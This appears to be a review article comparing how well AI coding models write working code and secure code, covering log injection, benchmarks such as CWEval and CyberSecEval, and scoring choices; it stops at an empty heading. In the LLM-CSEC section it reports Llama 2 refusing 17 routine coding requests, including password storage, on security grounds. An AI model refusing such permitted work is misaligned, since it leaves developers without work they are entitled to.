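# Does better coding performance come with weaker security? General-purpose and closed AI models on code benchmarks, and the effect of step-by-step prompting

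## Code that works and code that is secure

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can write computer programs. A programmer describes a task in plain English or types the first lines of a function, and the model writes the rest. It is fairly easy to check whether the program works by running it, but harder to check whether an attacker could misuse it, because insecure code usually behaves normally until somebody sends it an input that no ordinary user would send. A program can therefore do everything its author wanted and still be dangerous to use. People usually compare AI models for coding by scores that measure only whether the program works.

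### A log that anyone can forge

Many programs keep a log, a text file with one line per event, so that someone can later work out what happened. Suppose a developer wants a short function, in the programming language Python, that records each message a user sends. A model might return this:

```python
def log_message(path, timestamp, msg):
    with open(path, "a") as log:
        log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
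```

The function opens the log file and adds a line made up of the time, the word "Received" and the message. The `\n` at the end stands for a line break. If a user sends `Hello` at 09:15, the log gains this:

```
[09:15] Received: Hello
```

A functional test is a small piece of code that calls a function with an ordinary input and compares the result with the right answer. Here it would send `Hello` and pass the function because the output contains the line above.

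Now another user sends a message with a line break inside it:

```
Hello\n[09:16] Received: Please cancel my order
```

The function copies the message into the file as it stands, line break included, and the log gains two lines:

```
[09:15] Received: Hello
[09:16] Received: Please cancel my order
```

Only one message came in, at 09:15, but the log contains two, and nothing in the file marks the lower one as fake.

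The logged text in this example is real, but the rest is invented. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports this flaw in Python code from nearly every AI model tested. The harm may be slight when the log records chat messages. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, gives a more harmful example, in which a program logs the user name from each failed login. An attacker enters a name that contains a line break and a made-up warning, and the log then shows a failed login by "administrator" that never happened.

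The repair is one extra line at the top of the function:

```python
    msg = msg.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
```

The fix deletes the two characters that normally end a line, the newline (`\n`) and the carriage return (`\r`). The attacker's message now appears on a single line, which looks odd but no longer passes for two entries. `Hello` comes out unchanged, so the functional test still passes. Even a fix this small is easy to get slightly wrong. The sample fix in GitHub's *Log Injection*, a help page for programmers, removes a carriage return only when a newline follows it. It leaves a lone carriage return in place, and Python also treats that character as the end of a line when it reads a text file in its default mode.

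A security test distinguishes the original function from the repaired one by running each on an attack input and checking whether it behaves insecurely. For the logger, the test sends the message with the hidden line break and fails the function if the log grows by more than one line. The original fails and the repaired version passes, but a function that writes nothing would also pass. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, criticise earlier security tests because a useless program that does nothing can avoid every attack. Their set of tasks, CWEval, therefore runs functional and security tests on the same program. Each task comes with at least two solutions that the researchers wrote, one that works but fails the security tests and one that passes everything. These solutions show that code can do the task and still be insecure, and that making it secure need not remove any required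 behaviour.

Some security tests check how a program runs rather than what it outputs. Peng and colleagues set a time limit to catch code that an attacker could keep running for hours. C lets code read memory it should not, so they run C programs with a tool that reports such access.

Passing functional or security tests does not prove that code is correct or secure. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore call code that passes its functional tests "functionally plausible". The word "secure" calls for the same caution, because it means that the code withstood the attacks that testers thought to try.

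The logger's flaw is listed as *CWE-117* in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The entry covers programs that put outside input into a log without neutralising its special characters, which most people call log injection. According to MITRE, attackers can use it to cover their tracks or throw suspicion on someone else, and sometimes to attack the software that processes the log.

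A weakness in this sense is a type of mistake, and a vulnerability is a place in a particular program where an attacker can exploit such a mistake. If `log_message` only ever receives text the program itself composed, the code has the weakness, but no outsider can exploit it. Researchers who count vulnerabilities in AI-written code often ignore this distinction, although it affects how alarming their percentages are.

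### Why the usual benchmarks miss the flaw

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with tests attached. A model's score is roughly the share of tasks for which its code passes the tests.

OpenAI introduced HumanEval, one of the best-known code benchmarks, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 short problems, each with a description of the function to write and an average of 7.7 tests. The problems were written by hand because the models had trained on much of GitHub, the code-sharing site, where solutions to many existing exercises were already public. SWE-bench is closer to everyday work. A model gets an existing software project and a report of a problem in it, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Santos de Moura and colleagues name both benchmarks among the rankings that developers consult when they choose a model.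 Both count passes on functional tests.

Suppose HumanEval had a 165th problem that asked for the logging function. The test would send `Hello`, and the insecure version would pass. A model that always removed line breaks would get the same score as one that never did. More tests of the same kind would not change this, because none of them would contain malicious input.

HumanEval is also limited by its tasks. Peng and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this type lean towards algorithms and seldom involve files, other programs or sensitive data. An attacker can exploit a function that writes a log in ways that wouldn't work on one that adds up a list of numbers. Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) report in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* that Yetiştiren and colleagues found no significant security flaws in three coding assistants' answers to HumanEval's problems,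 but acknowledged that the problems are meant to test whether code works. Finding no flaws is weak evidence about how securely a model writes code when the tasks contain nothing to attack.

SWE-bench draws on real projects, where security can matter a good deal, so its weakness as a measure of security is mostly in its tests. A change that fixes the reported problem but opens a security hole still counts as a success unless a test happens to cover the hole.

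A high functional score remains good evidence of coding skill, but it doesn't measure security. Users notice and discard code that does the wrong thing, as Peng and colleagues observe, but those without security training also tend to miss vulnerabilities in code that works.

### Kinds of model

Comparisons of AI-written code sort models in two ways, by who can get hold of them and by what their developers trained them for.

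A closed model is available only as a service. Users send it requests over the internet and never receive its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models are closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen series, and run it on their own machines. Researchers can lose access to a closed model when the company stops offering it. Santos de Moura and colleagues wanted to include Gemini 1.5 Pro in their 2026 comparison, but Google no longer offered it, so they had to reuse another team's older results.

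A general-purpose model is trained for many kinds of task, including programming, while a code-specialised model has had training aimed mainly at programming. Either kind can be closed or open-weight. Qwen 3 Coder is code-specialised and open-weight, while GPT-5 is general-purpose and closed. Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, was code-specialised and closed. OpenAI made it by further training the general-purpose GPT-3 on code from GitHub.

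### Two meanings of "step by step"

Researchers have also asked whether a model writes safer code if it reasons before it answers. "Reasoning before answering" can mean two different things, which people often confuse.

Chain-of-thought prompting changes the user's request without changing the model. In the original form, as described by Tony and colleagues, the user shows the model a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, then sets the task. A lighter variant, zero-shot chain-of-thought, needs no examples. The user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", the model writes out its steps, and the user asks for the final answer in a follow-up prompt.

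Reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are trained to work through a problem at length without being asked. The intermediate text can be so long that Santos de Moura and colleagues had to raise CWEval's original limit of 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer to as much as 65,536. Some of these models have a setting, reasoning effort, that controls how much they think before answering. In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues set it to "none" for GPT-5.2 so that extra thinking time would not affect their comparison with older GPT versions.

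Part of the confusion comes from using "chain of thought" for the intermediate text both when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and when a model has been trained to reason. Evidence about the prompt does not carry over to the training. If GPT-4 writes safer code after the words "step by step", that shows only the effect of the prompt. If GPT-5 writes safer code than GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, the comparison alone cannot show that reasoning was the cause, because many other things changed between the two models.

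### Where the concern began

Two months after GitHub released Copilot, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had it complete 89 unfinished pieces of code and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, August 2021). Khoury, Avila and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for 21 small programs and judged 5 of them secure without further prompting (*How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, April 2023).

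These figures come from models that are several generations old. People still quote them as the rate at which AI writes insecure code, but they weren't that even at the time. Pearce and colleagues chose situations where a naive answer could contain a serious weakness, so their 40% is probably well above the rate for everyday programming. They also counted a program as vulnerable if it contained the weakness, whether or not an attacker could have exploited it, and they did not check whether the programs worked. The figure from Khoury and colleagues may instead understate the rate of insecure code. They also picked tasks that invite a particular attack, but they called a program secure if it withstood that attack, even when it had other obvious holes.

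The researchers' conversations with ChatGPT remain more relevant than their count of failed programs. One program stored users' passwords without any protection. When the researchers asked whether this followed good security practice, ChatGPT said it did not and wrote a version that scrambled the passwords properly. In this case, at least, the model could produce a secure version but did not do so until someone raised the subject. Prompting of this sort led to secure versions of 7 of the 16 programs that had failed.

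Other exchanges in the same experiment make it less clear that stopping to think would have been enough. When asked in general terms whether a program that handled zip archives was secure, ChatGPT said it was. It acknowledged the attacks specific to zip files only after the researchers named them. It also called one program vulnerable when it was probably safe.

Much more capable models have come out since, along with tests that check function and security on the same program. Researchers can now ask with some precision whether security falls, lags behind or keeps pace as models get better at writing code that works, and whether step-by-step reasoning, prompted or trained, makes the code any safer.

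## Three views of how coding skill and security are related

Researchers disagree about what happens to security as models get better at writing code that works. Some see a trade-off, in which more capable models write more insecure code. Others think security lags, improving more slowly than functionality and catching up only if developers train for it. A third group reports joint progress, with newer models writing safer code than older ones, though none of them is safe. The trade-off view is the oldest, and much of its support comes from two sets of tests on models from 2023 and earlier.

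### Two early results behind the trade-off view

The better known of the two is *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which a team at Meta published in December 2023. The team tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. They used static analysis, which scans a program's text for known insecure patterns without running it. Their scanner looks for 189 patterns, belonging to 50 CWE types in eight programming languages. They first ran it over open-source software to find risky code written by human programmers, then built a test around each instance. In one kind of test, the model received the ten lines before the risky code and had to continue from there. In the other, the model wrote code from a plain-English instruction that a language model had generated from the risky code.

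On average, 30% of the models' answers contained an insecure pattern. A manual check found that 96% of the answers the scanner flagged were insecure, and that it caught 79% of the insecure answers. Bhatt and colleagues reported that models with more coding skill tended to suggest insecure code more often, in both kinds of test and within single programming languages. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a 2026 review of test sets for malicious code, still presents this as the study's main observation.

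The study measured coding skill with BLEU, a score for how closely one text matches another, rather than by running the code to see whether it worked. It compared each answer with the original code behind the test, which had been chosen because it was insecure. Take a test built around `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that it fits in the memory set aside for it. A model that wrote `strcpy` again would raise its quality score by matching the original but fail the security test, while a model that chose a safer way to copy would pass the security test but lose quality points. The method therefore built in some of the link between skill and insecurity, and the published averages don't show how much.

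In *SALLM*, Siddiq, da Silva Santos and colleagues (2024) gave five models 100 Python tasks covering 45 CWE types. They collected ten programs per task at each of several temperatures, a setting for how random a model's output is. They scanned the programs with CodeQL, a static analyser, and also ran them through functional and security tests. GPT-4 was generally the best at writing working code, and StarCoder, an open-weight model specialised for code, was the worst. At a temperature of 0.4, 47.1% of GPT-4's programs worked, against 9.2% of StarCoder's. But 52.4% of GPT-4's programs failed the security test by behaving insecurely, against 35.9% of StarCoder's, and CodeQL also flagged GPT-4's programs more often.

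Siddiq and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 does not write the most secure code, and that users face a trade-off when they choose a model. Their own figures already complicated this conclusion. At most temperatures, StarCoder had the fewest tasks on which all five attempts were free of detected vulnerabilities.

### Why skill might make code less secure

Bhatt and colleagues speculated that a model that is better at learning patterns from human-written code will also pick up more of the insecure ones. Public code contains many insecure patterns. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of MD5, a way of scrambling passwords that attackers can undo. Programming languages still include it so that old software keeps running. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes earlier tests in which many models ignored security features recently added to Java and wrote in an older, less safe style.

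This explains why models write insecure code at all, but not quite why better models would write more of it. The same public code also contains safe practices, which a better learner should pick up too. The explanation works best where the insecure practice is the usual one, or where the surrounding code already suggests it. Ten lines leading up to a call to `strcpy` are such a case, so the Meta tests were well suited to finding the effect.

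Another proposed cause is the way developers reward models during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to high rewards. The simplest reward for code is the share of functional tests that a program passes. Under this rule, the log function that lets anyone forge entries and its repaired version would both earn full marks, so training would not favor the extra line. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a reward that is 60% function and 40% security, with the security part falling whenever a scanner finds an insecure pattern. In the pilot, the scanner found no insecure patterns, so every program got the same security score and the model could learn nothing from that score.

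A reward for passing tests does not push a model toward either secure or insecure code. If this reward is the main cause of weak security, security should drift or improve slowly while functional correctness improves quickly. That pattern is closer to the lag view than to a trade-off.

Under the last mechanism, however, skill can do harm, because better models attempt more elaborate code, which has more places to go wrong. Cannavale and colleagues found that the newest GPT and Claude models they tested wrote C code that read memory it should not, a mistake the oldest versions had avoided. They attributed this to the newer models' attempts at clever low-level optimisation. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a similar problem in a text-search task. Earlier models searched for the user's exact words, but the newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated those words as a regular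 expression, a pattern written in a small language for describing text. Some patterns take an extremely long time to match, so a user who controls both the pattern and the text can tie up the program. Both cases show added skill bringing a new weakness, but they are narrow, and Santos de Moura and colleagues warn that several weakness types in their benchmark rest on only one or two tasks.

### Counting insecure programs from a model that seldom finishes

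The main objection to the early results is that a weak model writes fewer working programs, so it has fewer chances to write insecure ones. Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 100 programs. Ten of the weak model's programs work and 80 of the strong model's do, and half of each model's working programs are open to attack. A working program from either model is equally likely to be insecure, but the weak model has produced 5 insecure working programs and the strong one 40. Comparing those totals makes the weak model look eight times safer.

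Researchers can avoid this mistake by reporting three numbers for the same programs. With one attempt per task, the functional score is the share of programs that work, here 10% and 80%. The joint score is the share that work and pass the security tests, here 5% and 40%. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security tests, which is 50% for both models.

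The do-nothing program that avoids every attack also turns up in practice. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, describe a model that wrote a working but insecure program for creating files. After they applied a technique meant to steer it towards secure code, the model wrote only the import lines and the first line of the function.

Siddiq and colleagues did not publish a joint score or a conditional vulnerability rate, so we can't tell from their tables whether StarCoder's working programs were safer than GPT-4's. Their results do contain something like an accidental experiment, because the share of GPT-4's programs that worked fell by more than half at a temperature of 0.8 and recovered at 1.0.

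| Model and temperature | Worked | Behaved insecurely when run | Flagged by CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 0.4 | 9.2% | 35.9% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4, 0.4 | 47.1% | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4, 0.6 | 44.5% | 49.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4, 0.8 | 20.7% | 16.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4, 1.0 | 42.1% | 47.8% | 43.9% |

When fewer of GPT-4's programs worked, far fewer behaved insecurely. At 0.8, GPT-4 no longer tested as the less secure of the two models. But CodeQL, which analyzes code without running it, flagged about as many programs as before. Most likely, GPT-4's code was just as insecure, but many of the programs didn't run well enough for the security test to catch them.

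The same problem affects StarCoder. At 0.4, the share of tasks on which the programs passed the security test was 18% for both models. Fewer of StarCoder's programs behaved insecurely, but no more of them were shown to be secure. The rest fell into neither group, probably because they did not run. CodeQL's results look better for StarCoder, with no flaw found on 79% of tasks. But only 9.2% of StarCoder's programs worked, so most of those clean results must be for programs that did not work.

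The counting artefact may not explain all of the apparent trade-off. StarCoder passed the security test more often than GPT-4 at temperatures of 0.6 (21 tasks against 12) and 1.0 (18 against 12), but these differences are small given that there were only 100 tasks. The artefact seems to account for much of the trade-off, and what remains seems too uncertain to support a general claim.

Better evidence for the trade-off view comes from *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), which removes the artefact by counting vulnerabilities only among programs that work. Larger open-weight models still tended to have higher vulnerability rates, and the link was stronger when the prompts were less well formed. The paper treats this as an association, not an effect of size, because the models came from different families with different training data. By contrast, in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code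 Generation* (2026), the secure share of working programs was about 46% for Llama 2 and 62% for the more capable Llama 3. This improvement almost disappears when all programs are counted, working or not, with security rates of 63% for Llama 2 and 65% for Llama 3.

### Security as a separate goal

Cannavale and colleagues argue that security lags behind function. In their tests of successive model versions, the models already wrote working code for most tasks, but their ability to write secure code improved more slowly. They conclude that security does not automatically improve with function and that developers have to aim for it explicitly.

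The best argument for this view is that some of the remaining mistakes are easy to avoid. Stopping an attacker from forging log entries takes one line, and any model that can write a complicated program can write that line. If general skill were enough, this flaw should have been among the first to disappear, yet it persists in nearly every model tested. Insecure code in general has not become rare either. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models failed CWEval's security tests.

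Training aimed at security helps. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.39% on security measures after further training on a data set about vulnerabilities, with gains for every model. This doesn't establish the lag view's stronger claim, that such training is necessary. To test that claim, researchers would need to know which models had received security training, and companies rarely publish enough about their training for them to find out.

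### Safer in absolute terms

Santos de Moura and colleagues accept that a gap remains but object to the slogan "smarter, but not safer". In all seven model families they followed, the newest large model produced more code that both worked and was secure than the first one did. Developers want code that is both, and by that standard the newer models are better.

One comparison of models by size supports the same view. *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark in which models write code for whole software projects, reports security scores of 33.57, 45.46 and 48.03 for three models of increasing size from the Qwen3-Instruct series. Because the models belong to one series, differences between companies cannot explain the rise.

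The weakness of the joint-progress view is that a joint score can rise just because more of a model's code works, even if the working code is no more secure. In the example of the two models with 100 programs each, the joint score rose from 5% to 40% although working programs were as likely to be insecure as before. Someone who receives a program benefits from a higher joint score whatever the cause, but someone who already knows that the program works, and wonders whether to trust it, is better off only if the conditional vulnerability rate has fallen.

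### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations as models improve:

| View | Functional score | Joint score | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Rises | Falls in the strong version; in the weaker one it may rise, but by less than the functional score | Rises |
| Lag | Rises, then levels off near the top | Rises, but stays well below the functional score | Stays high or falls slowly, and falls faster after training aimed at security |
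| Joint progress | Rises | Rises | Falls in the strong version; the weaker one makes no prediction |

Only the strong versions of these views contradict each other. Suppose an old model writes working code 50% of the time and 20% of that working code is insecure, while its successor writes working code 90% of the time and 40% of it is insecure. The joint score rises from 40% to 54%, as the joint-progress view predicts, and the conditional vulnerability rate doubles, as the trade-off view predicts.

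Dai and colleagues found an example of this when they tested two older closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4o, on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They counted a program as secure if none of three scanners found a flaw. The functional score rose from 50.8% to 60.4% and the joint score from 32.2% to 37.7%, so the newer model was safer in absolute terms. But security lagged behind functionality, as the functionality-security gap (the functional score minus the joint score) widened from 18.6 to 22.7 points. The conditional vulnerability rate was practically unchanged, working out at 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 38% for GPT-4o.

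On a second set of 1,201 tasks, chosen for their security risks, the joint score again rose slightly from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, but the conditional vulnerability rate also rose, from 46% to 54%. The tasks were so hard that only about 69 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs and 105 of GPT-4o's worked, too few to tell whether the higher vulnerability rate reflects a trade-off or chance.

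## How security and performance are scored

Every figure in this dispute depends on how researchers decided whether each program was secure and how they combined thousands of those decisions into one number. Different choices can make the same model look much better or worse.

### How CWEval judges a program

Both studies of successive model versions, by Cannavale and colleagues and by Santos de Moura and colleagues, used the tasks in CWEval. Peng and colleagues based each CWEval task on the documentation of a known weakness. In one task, the program has to check a web address before redirecting someone to it. The description makes clear that the address comes from a user. Without that detail, a model could reasonably trust the address, and omitting the check would not be a mistake.

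Peng and colleagues wanted to imitate a user who isn't thinking about attacks, so the descriptions contain no security hints, not even a variable name with "safe" in it. They also tried the descriptions on ordinary models and rewrote the confusing ones. As a result, a model that fails a functional test probably wrote bad code rather than misunderstood the request.

The model receives the start of a source file, which includes the libraries it may use, the first line of a function and a comment on what the function should do. It then writes the rest of the function. The functional test and the security test each run the program, and the testing software records the two results separately.

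The secure and insecure sample solutions that come with each task also check the tests. A security test that passed every solution, or failed every solution, would give the wrong result on one of the samples.

The full set has 119 tasks, covering 31 CWE types in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Many tasks repeat the same situation in another language, because Peng and colleagues had language models translate tasks between programming languages and then corrected the translations by hand. Santos de Moura and colleagues treat all 119 as independent in their significance tests, which probably makes their results look a little more certain than they are.

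### Reading the code or running it

Most earlier benchmarks used static analysis instead. A scanner can check for hundreds of insecure patterns at once, including ones that no tester thought to attack, and many scanners work on code that doesn't run. But a scanner recognises only particular ways of writing a mistake, so it can miss the same mistake written differently.

Suppose a program accepts any web address that contains `example.com`. An attacker who owns `attacker.net` can then send people to `example.com.attacker.net`. CodeQL's rule for this mistake looks for three common Python text checks (`in`, `startswith` and `endswith`). CodeQL missed two insecure checks that Peng and colleagues wrote in a slightly different form, and it also flagged a secure one.

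Misses like these can be very common. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier test of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. Even if all of CodeQL's warnings were correct, it caught only a quarter of the flawed samples.

The scanner in Meta's CyberSecEval did better, catching 79% of the insecure answers. It flagged 30% of all answers, but after allowing for its misses and false alarms, about 36% would actually be insecure. It did much worse on the code from which Meta built the tests. Peng and colleagues report that it flagged only 562 of 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable, because it handled incomplete fragments poorly.

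A scanner can rank models incorrectly because the share of flaws it misses depends on how each model writes code. If it missed the same share in every model's code, the ranking would still be correct. But if a new model makes an old mistake in an unusual form that the scanner misses, the new model will look safer than its predecessor.

Scanners also give different results for the same code. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, ran three scanners on C and C++ programs from ten models, and no CWE type appeared in all three sets of results. Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, found no problems in Gemini 1.5 Pro's programs, while CodeQL flagged 28 of the 82 files the model wrote under a neutral instruction.

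Some of this disagreement is only about labels, because the catalogue has several overlapping entries for code that writes past the end of its memory. One flaw can also appear under several CWE numbers. In GPT-3.5's programs, CodeQL reported 44 cases of CWE-252 and 44 of CWE-253, two closely related entries about function return values. The counts match almost exactly for the other models too, so CodeQL was probably reporting the same flaws twice. The number of CWE types in a model's code is therefore a poor measure of how insecure the code is.

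Dynamic tests avoid much of this because they check what a program does. Cannavale and colleagues chose them so that each failure would be a confirmed vulnerability rather than a theoretical warning. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. For example, a function that removes newlines from log messages but not carriage returns will pass any test that sends only newlines. It may also contain a different weakness that the test doesn't cover. For these tasks, the share of programs that dynamic tests find insecure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

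Dynamic tests also take a lot of work to write, so there are few of them. CWEval has fewer than four tasks per CWE type on average, even counting the translations. A model that almost always fails on a CWE type with only one or two tasks may just be bad at one particular function.

### From a hundred programs to one score

A model can write a secure program on one attempt and an insecure one on the next, so Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 100 programs for each task from each model. They scored the programs with a formula that became standard for functional tests through OpenAI's HumanEval and that Peng and colleagues extended to security.

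Say a model writes $n$ programs for task $i$. Of these, $p_i$ pass the functional test and $b_i$ pass both tests. Over $T$ tasks, the functional score and the joint score are

$$\text{func@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-p_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$$\text{func-sec@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-b_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ programs out of $n$. The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked at random all fail, so one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one succeeds. For the joint score, the same program has to pass both the functionality test and the security test.

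The other two measures follow from the same counts:

$$\text{gap}(k) = \text{func@}k - \text{func-sec@}k$$

$$\text{conditional vulnerability rate} = \frac{p-b}{p}$$

Here $p$ and $b$ are totals over the tasks being scored, which may be the whole benchmark or only the tasks for one weakness or one language. The rate does not depend on $k$, and it is undefined if none of the programs work.

Take a single task on which 90 of a model's 100 programs work, and 5 of those 90 are also secure:

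| | k = 1 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional score | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Joint score | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Functionality-security gap | 0.85 | 0.03 |

The conditional vulnerability rate is 94% whichever column one reads.

At k = 1, each formula gives the share of single answers that meet its criterion, and the gap is the share of answers that work but are insecure. These figures apply to a developer who takes the first answer, as most do.

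At k = 50, the scores measure whether the model can solve a task at least once in fifty tries. The gap is the share of tasks on which the fifty programs include a working one but no secure one. A small gap means the model can write the secure version, at least occasionally. This helps developers only if they have their own security test to pick the secure program out of the fifty.

Scores depend on the number of programs generated per task, $n$, as well as on $k$. Cannavale and colleagues generated ten programs per task and mainly reported results at $k = 10$. With $n$ and $k$ both equal to ten, a task scores 1 if at least one program succeeds, even by luck, and 0 otherwise. Their finding that models now write working code more than 90% of the time therefore refers to the chance of getting at least one working program in ten attempts.

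### One set of results, two conclusions

The table shows all four measures at k = 1 for two pairs of models. Asterisks mark values calculated from published figures by subtraction or division. For a whole benchmark, the conditional vulnerability rate is the gap at k = 1 divided by the functional score.

| Model | Functional score | Joint score | Gap | Conditional vulnerability rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
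| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31* | 45%* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.66* | 0.28 | 30%* |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17* | 55%* |
| Code Llama 7B with SafeCoder | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08* | 52%* |

How much Google's Gemini appears to have improved on security between early 2024 and early 2026 depends on the score used. The gap shrank by 0.027, a change that Santos de Moura and colleagues could not distinguish from chance, so the gap alone suggests no progress. The joint score suggests that Gemini became much safer, because the share of answers that work and are secure rose from 38% to 66%. Among working programs, the insecure share fell by a third.

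The two conclusions are compatible. Out of every 100 answers, Google's older model gave 38 that were secure and worked, 31 that worked but were insecure, and 31 that didn't work. The newer model gave 66, 28 and 6. It produced more secure programs and fewer broken ones, but almost as many that worked and were insecure. A company worried about how many vulnerabilities its developers will paste into its products has reason to look at that last group.

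The result also depends on $k$. At $k = 50$, Gemini's gap narrowed by 0.107, a statistically significant change. The newer model still often writes insecure code on a single try, but there are fewer tasks for which it never produces a secure solution.

Code Llama's results show the opposite error, in which a smaller gap is mistaken for better security. SafeCoder is a method of further training meant to make a model's code more secure. Its developers measured function on one set of tasks and security on another, and found much safer code with no loss of function. When Peng and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same programs, they found that SafeCoder cut the gap by half. The gap shrank because the model wrote half as many working programs as before and about half as many secure ones. The conditional vulnerability rate barely changed.

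Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-related operations. Ordinary coding benchmarks would not have revealed the loss because their tasks are mostly algorithmic.

The conditional vulnerability rate can also mislead, because it covers only the tasks a model solves. An old model might solve only easy tasks, where the obvious solution happens to be secure. If its successor solves those just as securely but also solves harder tasks where the obvious solution is insecure, the successor's rate will be higher even though it is no less secure on the tasks the old model could solve. Santos de Moura and colleagues report the functional and joint scores next to the gap so that readers can see which score changed.

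### Answers that contain no code

Like a program that does nothing, an empty file has no vulnerabilities. *LLM-CSEC* contains an unusually well documented case of the problem.

Shahid and colleagues wrote 84 requests for C and C++ programs, each built around a weakness in MITRE's catalogue. Every model received the whole set twice, once as "a helpful assistant" and once with an instruction that described it as good at writing secure code. The results for Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, seem to show that the security instruction worked very well:

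| Llama 2 7B, scanned with CodeQL | Neutral instruction | Security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Files with code | 83 | 62 |
| Files flagged | 8 | 3 |
| CWE types found | 11 | 2 |

Under the security instruction, however, Llama 2 produced no code for 22 of the 84 requests. It refused 17 on security grounds. For the other five, it described the steps in words or asked for more details.

Shahid and colleagues noticed the problem and divided the number of flagged files by the number of files that contained code. The flagged share still fell, from 10% to 5%. But the 62 remaining requests were probably safer to begin with, because several of the missing answers were to requests about writing past the end of a block of memory, one of the most common flaws in the files from the neutral run. Comparing only the requests that Llama 2 answered both times would have removed this bias. Another would have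 remained, because CodeQL can analyse C code only if it compiles, and Llama 2 was among the models whose code most often failed to compile.

Refusals can also distort a comparison in the other direction. Code Llama refused one request when given the neutral instruction but wrote the program when given the security instruction, and CodeQL found flaws in that program under four CWE numbers. The security instruction therefore appears to have done harm on that request, because the model wrote the program instead of refusing.

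Shahid and colleagues kept Llama 2 in their comparison because they thought its refusals showed real caution. This is partly reasonable, since a user who gets no program cannot install a vulnerable one. But they also point out that Llama 2 should have written secure code instead of just explaining what it would look like. One refused request involved storing a password, which is a routine task for programs.

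The joint score counts a refusal as a failure, just like a program that doesn't work, while the conditional vulnerability rate excludes refusals. Neither measure is available for *LLM-CSEC*, because Shahid and colleagues did not test whether the programs worked.

### A third of what?

Even when a study measures both function and security, a summary can mislead readers by changing the denominator of a percentage. This happened with a 2026 study of how four recent closed models build features for real software projects. The Weather Report, a research organisation, conducted the study, and Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for it.

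The study's main security figure is a range from 24% to 36%, but sources differ on what it is a percentage of. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, a web page that offers the study for download, says the models write working code 83% to 95% of the time and that 24% to 36% "of that code" is secure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) presents the range as the share of all answers that both worked and avoided the flaw. However, the summary line attached to a reprint of Lagonsin's article describes working code as secure "barely a third of the time".

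With models this capable, the mix-up changes the result only moderately because nearly all the answers work, but it matters much more when many answers fail. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on the older Claude 4 Sonnet with an earlier version of the same kind of task. The agent solved 11.8% of the tasks correctly and securely, and 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Secure, working solutions therefore made up about 12% of all its answers but 21% of its working ones.

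In the Weather Report study, the range more likely refers to the share of all answers. Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs*, a longer account, calls it "secure-and-functional success", which is another name for the joint score. But the same account says that 65% to 75% of working solutions were insecure, and the two ranges don't quite fit together. If 36% of a model's answers were secure and working, at most 62% of its working solutions could have been insecure, even if 95% of its answers worked.

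This may be because somebody subtracted the joint scores from 100 and rounded the results, which would count broken programs as insecure. Whichever reading is right, the published ranges imply that between 24% and 43% of working code is secure.

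## How leading models score on both counts

When researchers give several models the same tasks, the model that solves the most usually also writes the most code that both works and is secure. However, its working code is not necessarily more secure than that of other models. On one large benchmark, models that coded better wrote clearly more secure working code, but on another, coding skill barely predicted how secure a model's working code was.

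### Attacks on running servers

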